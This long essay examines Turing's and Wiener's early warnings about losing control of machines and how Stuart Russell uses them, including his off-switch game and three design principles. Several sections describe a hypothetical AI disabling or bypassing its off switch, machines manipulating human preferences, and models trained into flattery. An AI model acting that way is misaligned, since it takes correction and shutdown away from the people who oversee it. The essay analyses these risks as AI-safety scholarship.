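# Opening the case for AI risk with Turing's 1951 and Wiener's 1960 warnings

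## What did Turing say in 1951 and Wiener in 1960?

Warnings that people might lose control of intelligent machines are almost as old as the electronic computer. Two early ones came from Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician whose 1936 paper on an abstract computing machine became the theoretical basis for the modern computer. He broke German naval codes during the Second World War and worked at the Computing Machine Laboratory in Manchester from 1948. Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines.

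Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, often opens his case for AI risk with quotations from Turing and Wiener. In the first, from 1951, Turing expects machines to take control. In the second, from 1960, Wiener says that we must be sure of the purpose we put into a machine. Both concern what researchers now call the control problem, which is how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. Wiener's words come from a single article, but Turing gave two talks, both usually dated 1951, that differ on the question of control.

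### Turing's talk to the '51 Society

Turing gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951) on The '51 Society, a programme that the BBC Home Service made at its Manchester studio, in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. The regular panellists included Max Newman, the mathematics professor who had brought Turing to Manchester, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. The exact date is uncertain, and the Turing archive at King's College, Cambridge, dates the typescripts "c. 1951". In *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter of a memoir first published in 1959, Turing's mother, Sara Turing, calls his BBC talk of 15 May 1951 his first broadcast. If she was right, the '51 Society talk came later.

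Turing's talk, given in about 1951, did not appear in a book until 1959, when Sara Turing included the text in that memoir, *Alan M. Turing*, five years after her son's death. Her version contained errors, according to the philosopher Jack Copeland, editor of *The Essential Turing* (2004), who published a text from the typescript in 1999.

Most of the talk questions the common belief that no machine can think for you, and doesn't discuss danger. Turing conceded that the machines then on sale did one job over and over. He also conceded that, as follows from Gödel's theorem in logic, any reasoning machine will leave unanswered some questions that a mathematician could answer. But he replied that mathematicians make mistakes, and he thought the ability to find new methods always came with that risk. A machine free to make mistakes might find new methods too. He concluded that people could build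 machines that simulate the human mind "very closely".

Turing proposed educating the machine, starting with a fairly simple one and letting it learn from experience, because a machine that kept making the same mistake, and that no argument could correct, would impress nobody. The machine would have no hands or feet, so it would spend most of its time on chess, Go and perhaps bridge, and it would exchange typed remarks with its teacher. The teacher would be a competent schoolmaster who knew nothing of the machine's inner workings. A mechanic could repair the machine or set it back to an earlier state, but could take no part in the lessons. This rule was meant to prevent cheating, since a mechanic who chose the lessons could steer the machine into a form planned in advance.

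Turing proposed that the machine keep a chronological list of everything it had typed, read and played, with "indexes of experiences" for searching the list. To make a choice, it would look up similar situations, find what it chose then, and check whether the outcome was good or bad. If the precedents conflicted, it could at first use a crude rule such as a majority vote. To teach the machine which outcomes were good, the schoolmaster would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time the machine would come to treat as desirable whatever had regularly gone with pleasure, and the schoolmaster would no longer need to punish it, because signs of his anger would be enough. A tape of random digits would keep its experiences from wholly determining its behaviour. The design anticipates reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to get more reward.

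Turing turned to consequences only in the last paragraph, where he assumed "for the sake of argument" that such machines were a real possibility. He expected great opposition, some of it religious (he mentioned Galileo) and some from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. He thought the intellectuals would probably be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do keeping their intelligence up to the machines' standard. Once machine thinking had started, he expected it to soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded, in the line that Russell quotes, that "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". He ended the sentence, and the talk, with a reference to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

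The "therefore" leaves much unexplained. Turing gave reasons to think that machines would become more intelligent than people, but he did not say what such machines would want, how control would pass to them, or how bad that would be for anyone. The closest he came to explaining any of this was his reference to Butler.

Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) is a satire about a country whose people have destroyed their more advanced machines for fear of what they might become. The chapters called "The Book of the Machines" explain this fear, treating machines as living things that evolve and could one day surpass humanity. In *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's humour, Gonçalves (2023) finds the same idea in a 1948 report by Turing that doesn't name Butler. Among the objections to intelligent machines, Turing listed people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power,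 and he compared the prospect to another animal species superseding us. He had therefore already considered the idea when he made the closing remark of his 1951 talk, although scholars disagree about how seriously he meant it.

### Turing's BBC talk of 15 May 1951

*Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951) is a separate text, which Turing read on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951 and which the BBC repeated on 3 July. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, that a BBC producer met Turing in 1950, noticed a hesitation in his speech and advised against using him. A senior colleague, Christopher Holme, overruled the advice. The talk was the third of five by British computing pioneers, according to Jones (2004), *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. The Third Programme was openly intellectual,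 and a typical broadcast drew around 90,000 listeners. No recording of Turing's talk survives, but his script does.

Turing's argument rests on the universality of digital computers, meaning that a digital computer with the right program and enough storage and speed can do the work of any other calculating machine. If the brain is a machine of that sort, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing admitted that nobody yet knew how to write such a program, and he guessed that it would need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. He then discussed a remark by Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a machine does only what we order, but he argued that we need not know what our orders will lead to, just as a gardener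 need not understand germination before planting a seed.

The passage on danger again comes late, and Turing introduced it while discussing irrational arguments. He said many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine simply because they dislike it, and he could see why. A machine that thinks might think better than we do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the human species would feel greatly humbled. In theory the pig or the rat might supersede us too, but we have lived beside them for so long without their getting much cleverer that we no longer worry about it. Turing thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and a proper cause for anxiety.

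This statement is milder than the one to the '51 Society. Turing left open whether the danger would ever arrive and whether an off switch would be enough to contain it. He did predict, with some confidence, a blow to human pride. The thousand years was an outer limit for the danger, not a forecast of when machines would seem to think. In the same talk, he thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely hard to tell it from a man.

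People at the time may not have heard the talk as a warning. The one review Jones could find, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly *The Listener*, complained about the difficulty of the talk and about the word "think". Armstrong wrote that he disliked the idea of a thinking machine, but not because it frightened him.

### Wiener's article in *Science*

Danger is the central subject of *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). The article, which is less than four pages long, appeared in *Science* on 6 May 1960. Wiener adapted it from a lecture he gave on 27 December 1959 at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal.

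Wiener argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations and "may be both effective and dangerous" for that reason. He wanted his readers to reject entirely the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and so must always remain subject to its maker. People who believed this, he wrote, had laughed off Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. They had some excuse in Butler's day, because machines then supplied only power, but the newer ones did a certain amount of thinking and communicating.

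Wiener's first reason for this was speed. People may in principle be able to understand anything their machines do, but not necessarily in time. A machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it was doing it, and criticism that arrives afterwards is useless. He compared this to a driver whose car hits the wall before his senses have told him to brake. The argument requires the machine to be faster than a human being, but not more intelligent.

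The second ground was learning. Wiener's working example was a checkers program written at IBM by Arthur Samuel, though Wiener named only the company. Samuel later replied to him in print. In Wiener's description, the simplest kind of game-playing machine gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces won or lost and freedom of movement, adds up the weights for each legal move, and plays the move with the highest total. An opponent soon finds its play rigid. A learning machine periodically reviews its past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the games it won, and then uses those. Tricks that used to beat it may then fail. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a machine could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it, which meant that it had escaped its maker's "completely effective control".

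Wiener acknowledged the machines' limits. The checkers player was clumsy in the endgame because it applied the same strategy at every stage, and chess machines had reached only a fair amateur standard. He thought the brain would remain better at some level of reasoning for a long time to come.

Wiener then turned from games to war. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would come to program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine couldn't be trained on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, as staff officers do, and so from the rules for winning that the games' designers had chosen. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, a machine that was working properly might well find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything its owners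 cared about, including national survival.

Wiener compared the machine to a slave. He wrote that slavery is not only cruel but self-contradictory, because the owner wants the slave to be both intelligent and obedient: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He reasoned that many clever Greek slaves must have controlled their less intelligent Roman masters, and that as machines improve, the machine dominance Butler foresaw likewise comes nearer. This part of the article is the closest to Turing's prediction, but it is more an analogy than an argument, because Wiener did not explain why a machine without a slave's own interests would dominate anyone.

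Wiener was more specific about why people might fail to step in. Stopping a machine takes information as well as the means to stop it. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. Similarly, when a machine works through its data faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This can happen even without advanced technology. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, he may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

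Old stories about magic follow the same pattern, and Wiener noted that the magic in them is literal-minded. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a charm to wish for £200. An official from his son's factory then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as a consolation. The man gets the sum he asked for, but he had not thought to mention the conditions that any human listener would have taken for granted.

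Wiener combines these points in the sentence that Russell quotes. He wrote that we need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what we truly want, rather than a "colorful imitation" of it, if we pursue our ends with a machine that we cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started. Such a machine acts so quickly and irrevocably that we lack the data to intervene before it has finished. The warning therefore applies most strongly where correction would come too late. If the owner of the bottle factory checked his stock every morning, he could correct a careless instruction in time.

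### Where the two men agree and differ

Both men took from Butler the idea that machines might come to rule humans, and both thought machines' ability to learn made it worth discussing again. Both also argued against people who are sure that a machine can never surprise its programmer. Wiener does not mention Turing, whose talk to the '51 Society was first published in the year of Wiener's lecture.

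Turing and Wiener have much less in common on how things would go wrong. Turing predicted that machines would become cleverer than people and at some stage take charge, but he said almost nothing about how this would happen. Wiener described a mechanism that requires only a badly stated goal and a machine too fast to correct, even if the machine is no smarter than people and has no wish for power. Turing mentioned switching machines off as something that might keep them subordinate, while Wiener gave a reason why people who could switch a machine off might still fail to do so in time.

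Turing came close to Wiener's problem in a part of his talk that is rarely quoted as a warning. The pleasure and pain keys are a way of putting a purpose into a machine, and a schoolmaster who pressed them carelessly could teach the machine a different purpose from the one he intended. Turing foresaw that his machine would make mistakes, but he did not discuss this one.

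## How does Russell use the two quotations?

The earliest dated uses of either quotation are from 2016, more than two years after Russell began warning about AI in public. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, Russell recalls first trying out his ideas in November 2013, before a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. He named five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including our extinction, a cure for ageing and a visit from a superior alien civilization. He thought the biggest would be superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. He also asked his listeners to imagine that aliens had announced they would arrive in 30 to 50 years. He said this news would cause pandemonium, yet people had reacted very little to the prospect of superintelligence.

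Russell told the Dulwich audience that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. He used the line about the biggest event again in April 2014, in a *Huffington Post* review of the film *Transcendence* that he wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. He writes that from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his own field might endanger humanity.

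### The argument before the quotations

Russell had made most of his argument before he added Turing and Wiener to it. In his 2014 Edge.org essay, *Of myths and moonshine*, he explained how a machine can do harm by pursuing exactly the objective it has. If a system controls many variables but its objective includes only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and the result may be terrible if people care about one of those. Russell compared this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he used a newer example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into a junkyard of them.

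Russell did cite one old warning in this period. His slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, quote the statistician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Russell gave a lecture with the same title in Cambridge in 2015. Its abstract, reproduced in Krakovna's *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (2015), starts from the warnings by Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates that were then filling the news. None of the three was an AI researcher, so starting with them invited the reply that the alarm came from outsiders.

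Wiener's sentence appears in two of Russell's publications from June 2016. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a technical paper that Russell wrote with three others, opens with it. Russell also quoted it in a popular article, Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, just after asking whether gorillas would regret having created humans. In November, the same four researchers quoted Turing's BBC talk at the start of a second technical paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In January 2017, Russell used both quotations in *Provably Beneficial AI*, showing Turing's and then Wiener's on consecutive slides, both headed with the question of what was bad about better AI.

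### The TED talk

A few months later, Russell (2017) used the two quotations in the same order in his TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. He began with progress in AI and its benefits. A machine had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, and machines would one day read everything people have ever written and make better decisions than we do. Since everything we value in civilization rests on our intelligence, he said, having much more of it could be the biggest event in human history.

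Russell then asked why people were saying that AI might end the human race, and whether this was a new idea that came only from Musk, Gates and Hawking. He answered by reading out Turing's remark that even if we could keep machines subservient by turning off the power, our species should feel greatly humbled. He gave the author and date only afterwards, so listeners heard the worry before learning it was 66 years old. He then introduced Turing as the father of computer science and, in many ways, of AI. Russell thus used the quotation to show that the worry predated the current headlines and came from a founder of the field.

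Russell next called this worry the "gorilla problem", the problem of making something more intelligent than your own species, as the ancestors of gorillas did a few million years ago. He showed gorillas meeting to discuss whether this had been a good idea and concluding that it had been a terrible one. The joke illustrates how the survival of a less intelligent species can come to depend on a more intelligent one. But AI developers have some choice about their machines, whereas gorillas' ancestors did not design humans or choose what humans would want.

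Russell treated the gorilla problem as a "queasy feeling" rather than a diagnosis. If greater intelligence were the whole problem, he said, the only solution would be to stop doing AI, which he refused to do because of the benefits and because he is an AI researcher. He therefore had to say more precisely what might go wrong, and he used Wiener's sentence about the purpose we put into a machine to do so.

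Russell told the audience that Wiener had written his warning shortly after watching an early program learn to play checkers better than its creator, and added that King Midas could have said the same. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got exactly that. His food, drink and relatives turned to gold, and he died in misery and starvation. Russell used the name "King Midas problem" for the mistake of stating an objective that doesn't match what we want, and said it is now called the value alignment problem.

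Russell argued that a capable machine has an incentive to prevent people from stopping and correcting it, which makes a bad objective more alarming. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its own off switch, even without a fear of death or a survival instinct, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Here Russell went beyond Wiener, who had explained failures to intervene by the machine's speed and the operators' lack of information.

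While reading out Turing's quotation, Russell paused to say that he would return to the idea of turning off the power. He did so halfway through the talk, when he showed a picture of a laboratory robot with a large red off switch on its back and asked whether the robot would let anyone press it. He spent the rest of the talk presenting his proposal for ensuring that it would.

### Two Turing quotations

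The off-switch paper and the two talks of 2017 quote Turing's BBC talk, with its remark about the power switch. By September 2020 Russell was opening talks with the blunter line from the '51 Society talk, in which Turing expects the machines to take control. Russell put this line on the first slide after the title in *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* and in *The Future of AI*, which he gave to a class of Berkeley students in spring 2021.

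A speaker who opens with the BBC passage, which mentions the off switch, can move easily to whether a switch would work. A speaker who opens with the '51 Society line, which is a prediction that people will lose control to machines, has to explain why that would happen and whether anyone can prevent it.

In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell (2022) takes this second route and never mentions Wiener. He observes that AI researchers seldom ask what would happen if they succeeded, and presents the '51 Society line as Turing's answer. He then reconstructs the reasoning behind it, making the same argument as the gorilla problem but without the gorilla example. Our intelligence gives us power over other species, and we are going to build systems more intelligent than ourselves, so we will have to keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than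 we are.

Russell then writes that he believes Turing was imagining machines that take control because they pursue fixed objectives, set by people, that conflict with human benefit. Turing's talk contains no such explanation. Russell is reading Wiener's mechanism into Turing's prediction.

The first chapter of *Human Compatible* does the reverse and gives the main role to Wiener. Russell says that pursuing ever more intelligent machines is a mistake because of how researchers have defined intelligence, not because of "some vague fear of being superseded." They call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Since machines have no objectives of their own, people supply them. Russell calls this approach the standard model and finds it in fields well outside AI, where control engineers minimize a cost, statisticians minimize a loss, and economists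 maximize utility or profit.

Russell credits Wiener with pointing out the drawback of the standard model in 1960. He writes that Wiener's "purpose put into the machine" is exactly the objective that such machines optimize. His contemporary example is the software that selects what people see on social media, usually to get as many clicks as possible. The software can do this by showing people what they like, or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell argues that it has learned to change people by making their politics more extreme. The example is useful to him because these programs are not especially intelligent. If he is right, a wrong objective can do great damage long before superintelligence. But in that chapter he asserts the political effects more than he demonstrates them.

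### The charge of Luddism

Russell has also named Turing and Wiener, without quoting them, to defend people who worry about AI against the charge that they fear technology. His early slides included the objection that such people were "just Luddites". He replied that he wanted AI research to continue, and that solving the control problem should be part of the field, as containment is part of fusion research. In a later set of slides, *AI: The Story So Far*, he asked whether Turing, Wiener, Gates and Musk were Luddites. In January 2017 he added Marvin Minsky to the list, one of the organizers of the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field.

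The charge mattered to Russell because he was proposing a research programme and needed his colleagues to join it. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) complained that critics had called their agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously" contested.

Russell gave his fullest reply in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an October 2019 *IEEE Spectrum* article based on a chapter of the book. He was answering Oren Etzioni, then the head of the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni had compared fear of killer robots to the fear felt by weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms, and said that such fear comes from not knowing what a new technology will do to us. Russell took this as accusing Musk and Hawking of Luddism. He replied that Hawking was no stranger to scientific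 reasoning and that Musk had supervised and invested in many AI projects. He added that it would be even less plausible to call Gates, Good, Minsky, Turing and Wiener unqualified to discuss AI.

This is a fair reply to Etzioni, because his point was about what the worriers knew. It would not persuade a critic who accepts that Turing and Wiener understood computers but thinks they were wrong about the danger. Russell had other replies for that critic. He argued that pointing out a risk doesn't mean denying the benefits, since nobody would be building advanced AI if it had none. He added that people will not enjoy those benefits if the risks go unmanaged. His example was nuclear power, an industry that added new capacity after Chernobyl at about a tenth of its earlier rate.

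Elsewhere in the same article, Russell used Turing's words against a different objection, made by many AI researchers, that we can always just switch a dangerous machine off. He noted that Turing had raised this possibility without putting much faith in it. Russell added that a superintelligent machine would have thought of the off switch too, so relying on it would be like planning to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares.

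### Russell's remedy

Russell treats the prediction he quotes as a problem to solve. In the abstract for *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*, a talk given after 2021, he argues that Turing had good reason to worry but was mistaken in treating doom as inevitable. In the 2016 article he asked whether researchers could tackle "Wiener's warning head-on", and in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he lists results that bear on "Turing's problem of control".

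His solution is to give up the standard model. He proposes three principles for designing machines:

- The machine's only objective is to bring about what people prefer.
- The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
- The machine learns about them mainly from human behaviour.

Russell's second principle is the unusual one. Wiener told people to be quite sure of the purpose they put into a machine, but Russell thinks they can seldom be sure, so he wants a machine that takes their uncertainty into account.

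In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why uncertainty would help. They describe a game in which a robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain how good the plan is. They prove that if the person decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

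In an invented example, a robot's plan is worth +50 to a person with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60 = 6. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, a well-informed person allows the plan when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30. Waiting is worth 24 more than acting at once, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

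The gain shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the plan is good, and it also depends on the person's judgment. The table shows the effect of the robot's confidence for the same plan. The last row gives the highest rate of human error, in either direction, at which waiting is still no worse than acting at once.

| | 60% sure | 99% sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of acting at once | 6 | 48.9 | 50 |
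| Value of waiting for a well-informed person | 30 | 49.5 | 50 |
| Gain from waiting | 24 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Human error rate that cancels the gain | 44% | 1.2% | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide whether to switch it off, and if the person might make any mistake at all, the robot does better to bypass the switch. This is a simple case of the standard model's problem. It also shows a limit of the remedy, because a robot will behave the same way when its certainty is mistaken.

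The robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off button. Russell made a similar point after his TED talk, when the host, Chris Anderson, asked why he didn't hardwire machines to obey any attempt to switch them off. Anderson also asked what would stop a very intelligent robot from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance. Russell replied that he wants the robot to learn, but that it should become more certain only as it becomes more correct. The off-switch theorem does not show how to design a robot that meets this requirement.

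Russell acknowledged other gaps in the 2022 essay. He wrote that people's actions often fail to reflect their preferences, that those preferences change and conflict with other people's, and that a machine might manipulate preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He also doubted that anyone could stop a malicious person from deploying an unsafe design.

### The quotations in other hands

Russell reached a much wider public in 2021, when he gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of radio talks. According to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), an announcement from CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley, he was the first computer scientist to give them, and the series would end with a way forward based on a new model for AI. A writer for Prospect who attended the first lecture later repeated Turing's warning in the magazine. The article combines the '51 Society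 line about machines taking control with the question from Turing's BBC talk about where we should be if machines think better than we do, as though Turing had said both on one occasion. It does not make clear which of these lines Russell had used in the lecture.

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, whose dismissal of AI risk Russell attacked in the *IEEE Spectrum* article, also credits Wiener with an early warning about what people now call the value-alignment problem. Pinker quotes one of Wiener's books rather than the 1960 article, so he may not have got the idea from Russell. In the quoted passage, Wiener compares a machine that can learn and make decisions to a djinnee, or genie. Pinker places the book in a genre he calls "tech prophecy", meaning dark warnings that the present age will suffer for its decadence.

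## Do the quotations say what they are used to say?

Russell quotes Turing and Wiener almost word for word but omits much of the surrounding text. The omitted text changes what each man seems to be warning about and, in Turing's case, raises doubt about whether he meant to warn anyone, though it doesn't contradict either quotation.

### Turing on machines taking control

In his 2022 essay, Russell joins two parts of Turing's last paragraph with an ellipsis. Turing first says that machine thinking would soon outstrip our powers, and then that we should expect the machines to take control.

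In the original, Turing's remark about machines outstripping our powers completes a joke. He has just said that intellectuals needn't fear for their jobs, because they would have plenty to do "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", and he gives the machines' rapid progress as the reason. Russell leaves out the first part of the joke and starts with the remark, so it reads as the opening of a solemn forecast.

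The ellipsis replaces the sentence in which Turing says that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. That sentence partly supports Turing's "therefore", since machines that never die can keep accumulating experience, while every person has to start again. Without it, the only reason left for the loss of control is the machines' greater intelligence, as in Russell's gorilla problem.

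Russell also ends the quotation before Turing's reference to Butler's *Erewhon*, which was Turing's only hint about how machines would take over. Gonçalves describes the theme of the novel's machine chapters as evolving machines displacing humans. This differs from Russell's own explanation, in which machines take control by pursuing fixed objectives that people gave them. Russell mentions the novel's ban on machines later in the same essay, but a reader of his quotation can't tell that Turing was pointing to a satire.

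Even so, Turing did make the prediction. He introduced it with "for the sake of argument", but he was only supposing that intelligent machines were possible, and he had spent the rest of the talk arguing that they were.

### Turing on feeling humbled

At TED, Russell read out a complete sentence from Turing's BBC talk. The problem is that he used it as evidence that the fear of AI ending the human race had "been around for a while".

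Turing's sentence begins "Even if we could keep the machines in a subservient position", so it is about what would happen if people stayed in control. Turing predicts that they would feel greatly humbled, and he mentions no harm to them. ("We should" is the older British form of "we would" here, not a recommendation.)

The next few lines, about the pig and the rat, would have supported Russell's point better. Turing speaks there of a "similar danger and humiliation", so he did see a danger as well as an embarrassment. But even in those lines he writes about another kind of being superseding us and doesn't mention extinction.

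### Was Turing warning anyone?

Gonçalves argues that readers have misjudged Turing's tone in opposite ways. Some have played the remarks down. Copeland called them "comic-strip stuff", and Proudfoot heard "gentle mockery", though with a "serious edge". Others have portrayed Turing as a scientist who, like Frankenstein, didn't care what he might unleash. Gonçalves thinks Turing was writing satire, or irony with a point, aimed at intellectuals who wanted to protect their power.

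His best evidence comes from a lecture Turing gave to the London Mathematical Society in 1947. Turing divided the people who would work with a new computer into "masters", who would plan its instructions, and "servants", who would feed it with cards. He said the computer would in time take over the work of both. But he saw "a very real danger" that the masters would hold the computer back by refusing to let it take over their work and by surrounding that work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish".

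Turing also wrote in his 1948 report that intellectual people had "more to lose" than others from a rival in intellectual power. He made a similar point when he joked to the '51 Society about intellectuals afraid for their jobs. In Gonçalves's reading, Turing hoped that individuals would bring up intelligent machines much as they bring up children, and that such machines would help spread power more evenly. If Gonçalves is right, Turing would have welcomed much of what he described.

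A speaker can tease his audience and still mean his forecast. Gonçalves accepts at least part of this objection, since he thinks Turing sincerely believed that such machines were possible. He quotes Turing's fellow mathematician Denis Williams, who recalled that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Whether Turing was sorry about the future he expected remains in dispute.

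The best evidence is the BBC talk, where Turing said that the danger "is certainly something which can give us anxiety". He said that speakers on this subject usually offer a grain of comfort by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, such as writing good English, but "I cannot offer any such comfort". This is hard to read as mockery. The passage also doesn't fit the idea that Turing wanted to humble intellectuals in particular, because he says that we would feel humbled "as a species", and the comparison with pigs and rats only makes sense for the whole species.

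Gonçalves's side could answer that Turing introduced the passage as an account of "irrational arguments", so the anxiety may belong to other people. But Turing thought it irrational to oppose the idea of a thinking machine simply because one dislikes it. He didn't say the dislike was groundless. He gave reasons for it and estimated when the danger might arrive.

Turing did not call for precautions. He ended the talk by recommending that we try to build a thinking machine, because he thought the attempt would help us find out how we think. He was probably making a serious forecast, enjoying the discomfort it caused, and feeling ambivalent about it himself. Russell can fairly cite him as expecting machines to take control, but not as believing that this would be a catastrophe.

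### Wiener's missing condition

At TED, Russell began Wiener's sentence at "We had better be quite sure". In the original, those words follow a long condition about machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for people to interfere in time. In one set of slides, Russell includes the part about interference, slightly misquoted, but leaves out speed and irrevocability.

With the condition included, people can stay safe either by getting the purpose right or by making sure they can correct the machine while correction still helps. The short version leaves only the first option, which is very demanding because hardly anyone can state in full what they want.

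Wiener's use of the sorcerer's apprentice shows why he cared about time. In the story, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the charm that stops the broom, he might have drowned before finding it, even though the charm existed.

The part of Wiener's sentence that Russell leaves out suits his own proposal better than the part he quotes. A robot that is unsure of its objective, and therefore lets people switch it off, keeps people able to interfere, but it doesn't satisfy Wiener's demand that we be sure of the purpose. Russell could have quoted the whole sentence and presented his work as a way of escaping Wiener's condition.

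The short version is still fair to Wiener's wider view. Just before the famous sentence, he wrote that when two agencies foreign to each other work together without fully communicating their purpose, we must expect unsatisfactory results. He didn't limit this to fast machines. He made the point again in February 1964, a few weeks before his death, in an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*. He said that anyone who trains a computer on war games had better be sure that the criterion for winning is what they really want and "not a formalization of what you want". A machine can be given the wrong purpose even if it is slow and its actions can be reversed, though speed and irreversibility make the mistake much more dangerous.

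Russell embellishes slightly when he introduces the quotation. He told the TED audience that Wiener wrote it shortly after he "watched" an early program learn to play checkers better than its creator. Wiener discusses such a program in the article but never says that he saw it play. To support his claim that these machines show originality, he appeals to "those who have played with them". He may have watched a game, but the article reads as if he relied on reports.

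### What else Wiener feared

Wiener worried at least as much about how people would use the new science as about badly chosen objectives. In his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, he wrote that it had great possibilities for good and for evil, and that its founders could only hand it over to the world as it was, "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". The passage appears online as Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*.

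Two years later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) hoped that machines would free people from drudgery but saw that they might also displace and dehumanize them. He expected demand for purely repetitive factory labour to end abruptly. He was less worried about machines taking over than he later became. He thought the machines of the time were far too crude to gain control of humanity by themselves, and that the real danger was that a person or a group would use them to increase their control over everyone else.

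By 1960, when a checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it, Wiener was writing that the machine dominance Butler foresaw was coming "nearer and nearer". He now took the possibility of machines escaping control more seriously, but his worry about purposes was older, since the genie passage that Pinker quotes comes from the 1950 book.

Wiener never stopped blaming people, though. When an interviewer from U.S. News & World Report asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he replied that there was definitely a danger and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". He said people worshipped gadgets and wanted to leave decisions to them. If man was not smarter than the machine, he said, the result would be suicide, not assassination. He thought people were using computers intelligently in only 10 per cent of cases.

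Russell emphasizes a different way of losing control, in which a machine disables its off switch. Wiener's lazy operators have a working switch but never think of using it. Russell takes a similar possibility seriously in the 2022 essay, where he imagines people growing steadily feebler as machines take over running civilization. He cites E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops" for this, but could equally have cited Wiener.

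### Purposes that nobody wrote down

Wiener's phrase "the purpose put into the machine" suited the checkers program exactly. Its designer decided that it should try to win, and learning changed only the weights it used to choose moves. The phrase suits large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, less well. Developers train a model to predict enormous amounts of text and then adjust it by rewarding the answers they prefer. They choose the text and the rewards, but nobody writes down the aims the model ends up with. Gonçalves (2024) observes in *Passed the Turing Test* that these models learn from experience without preprogramming, as Turing wanted, although he thinks they learn very inefficiently.

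Wiener's sentence therefore covers one way things can go wrong, which is that developers may reward the wrong thing. If the people rating answers prefer flattery, for example, training will produce a model that flatters, which is a good case of what Wiener called a "colorful imitation" of the purpose we desire. But a model may also pick up something from its training that no one intended to reward, and Wiener's sentence doesn't cover that.

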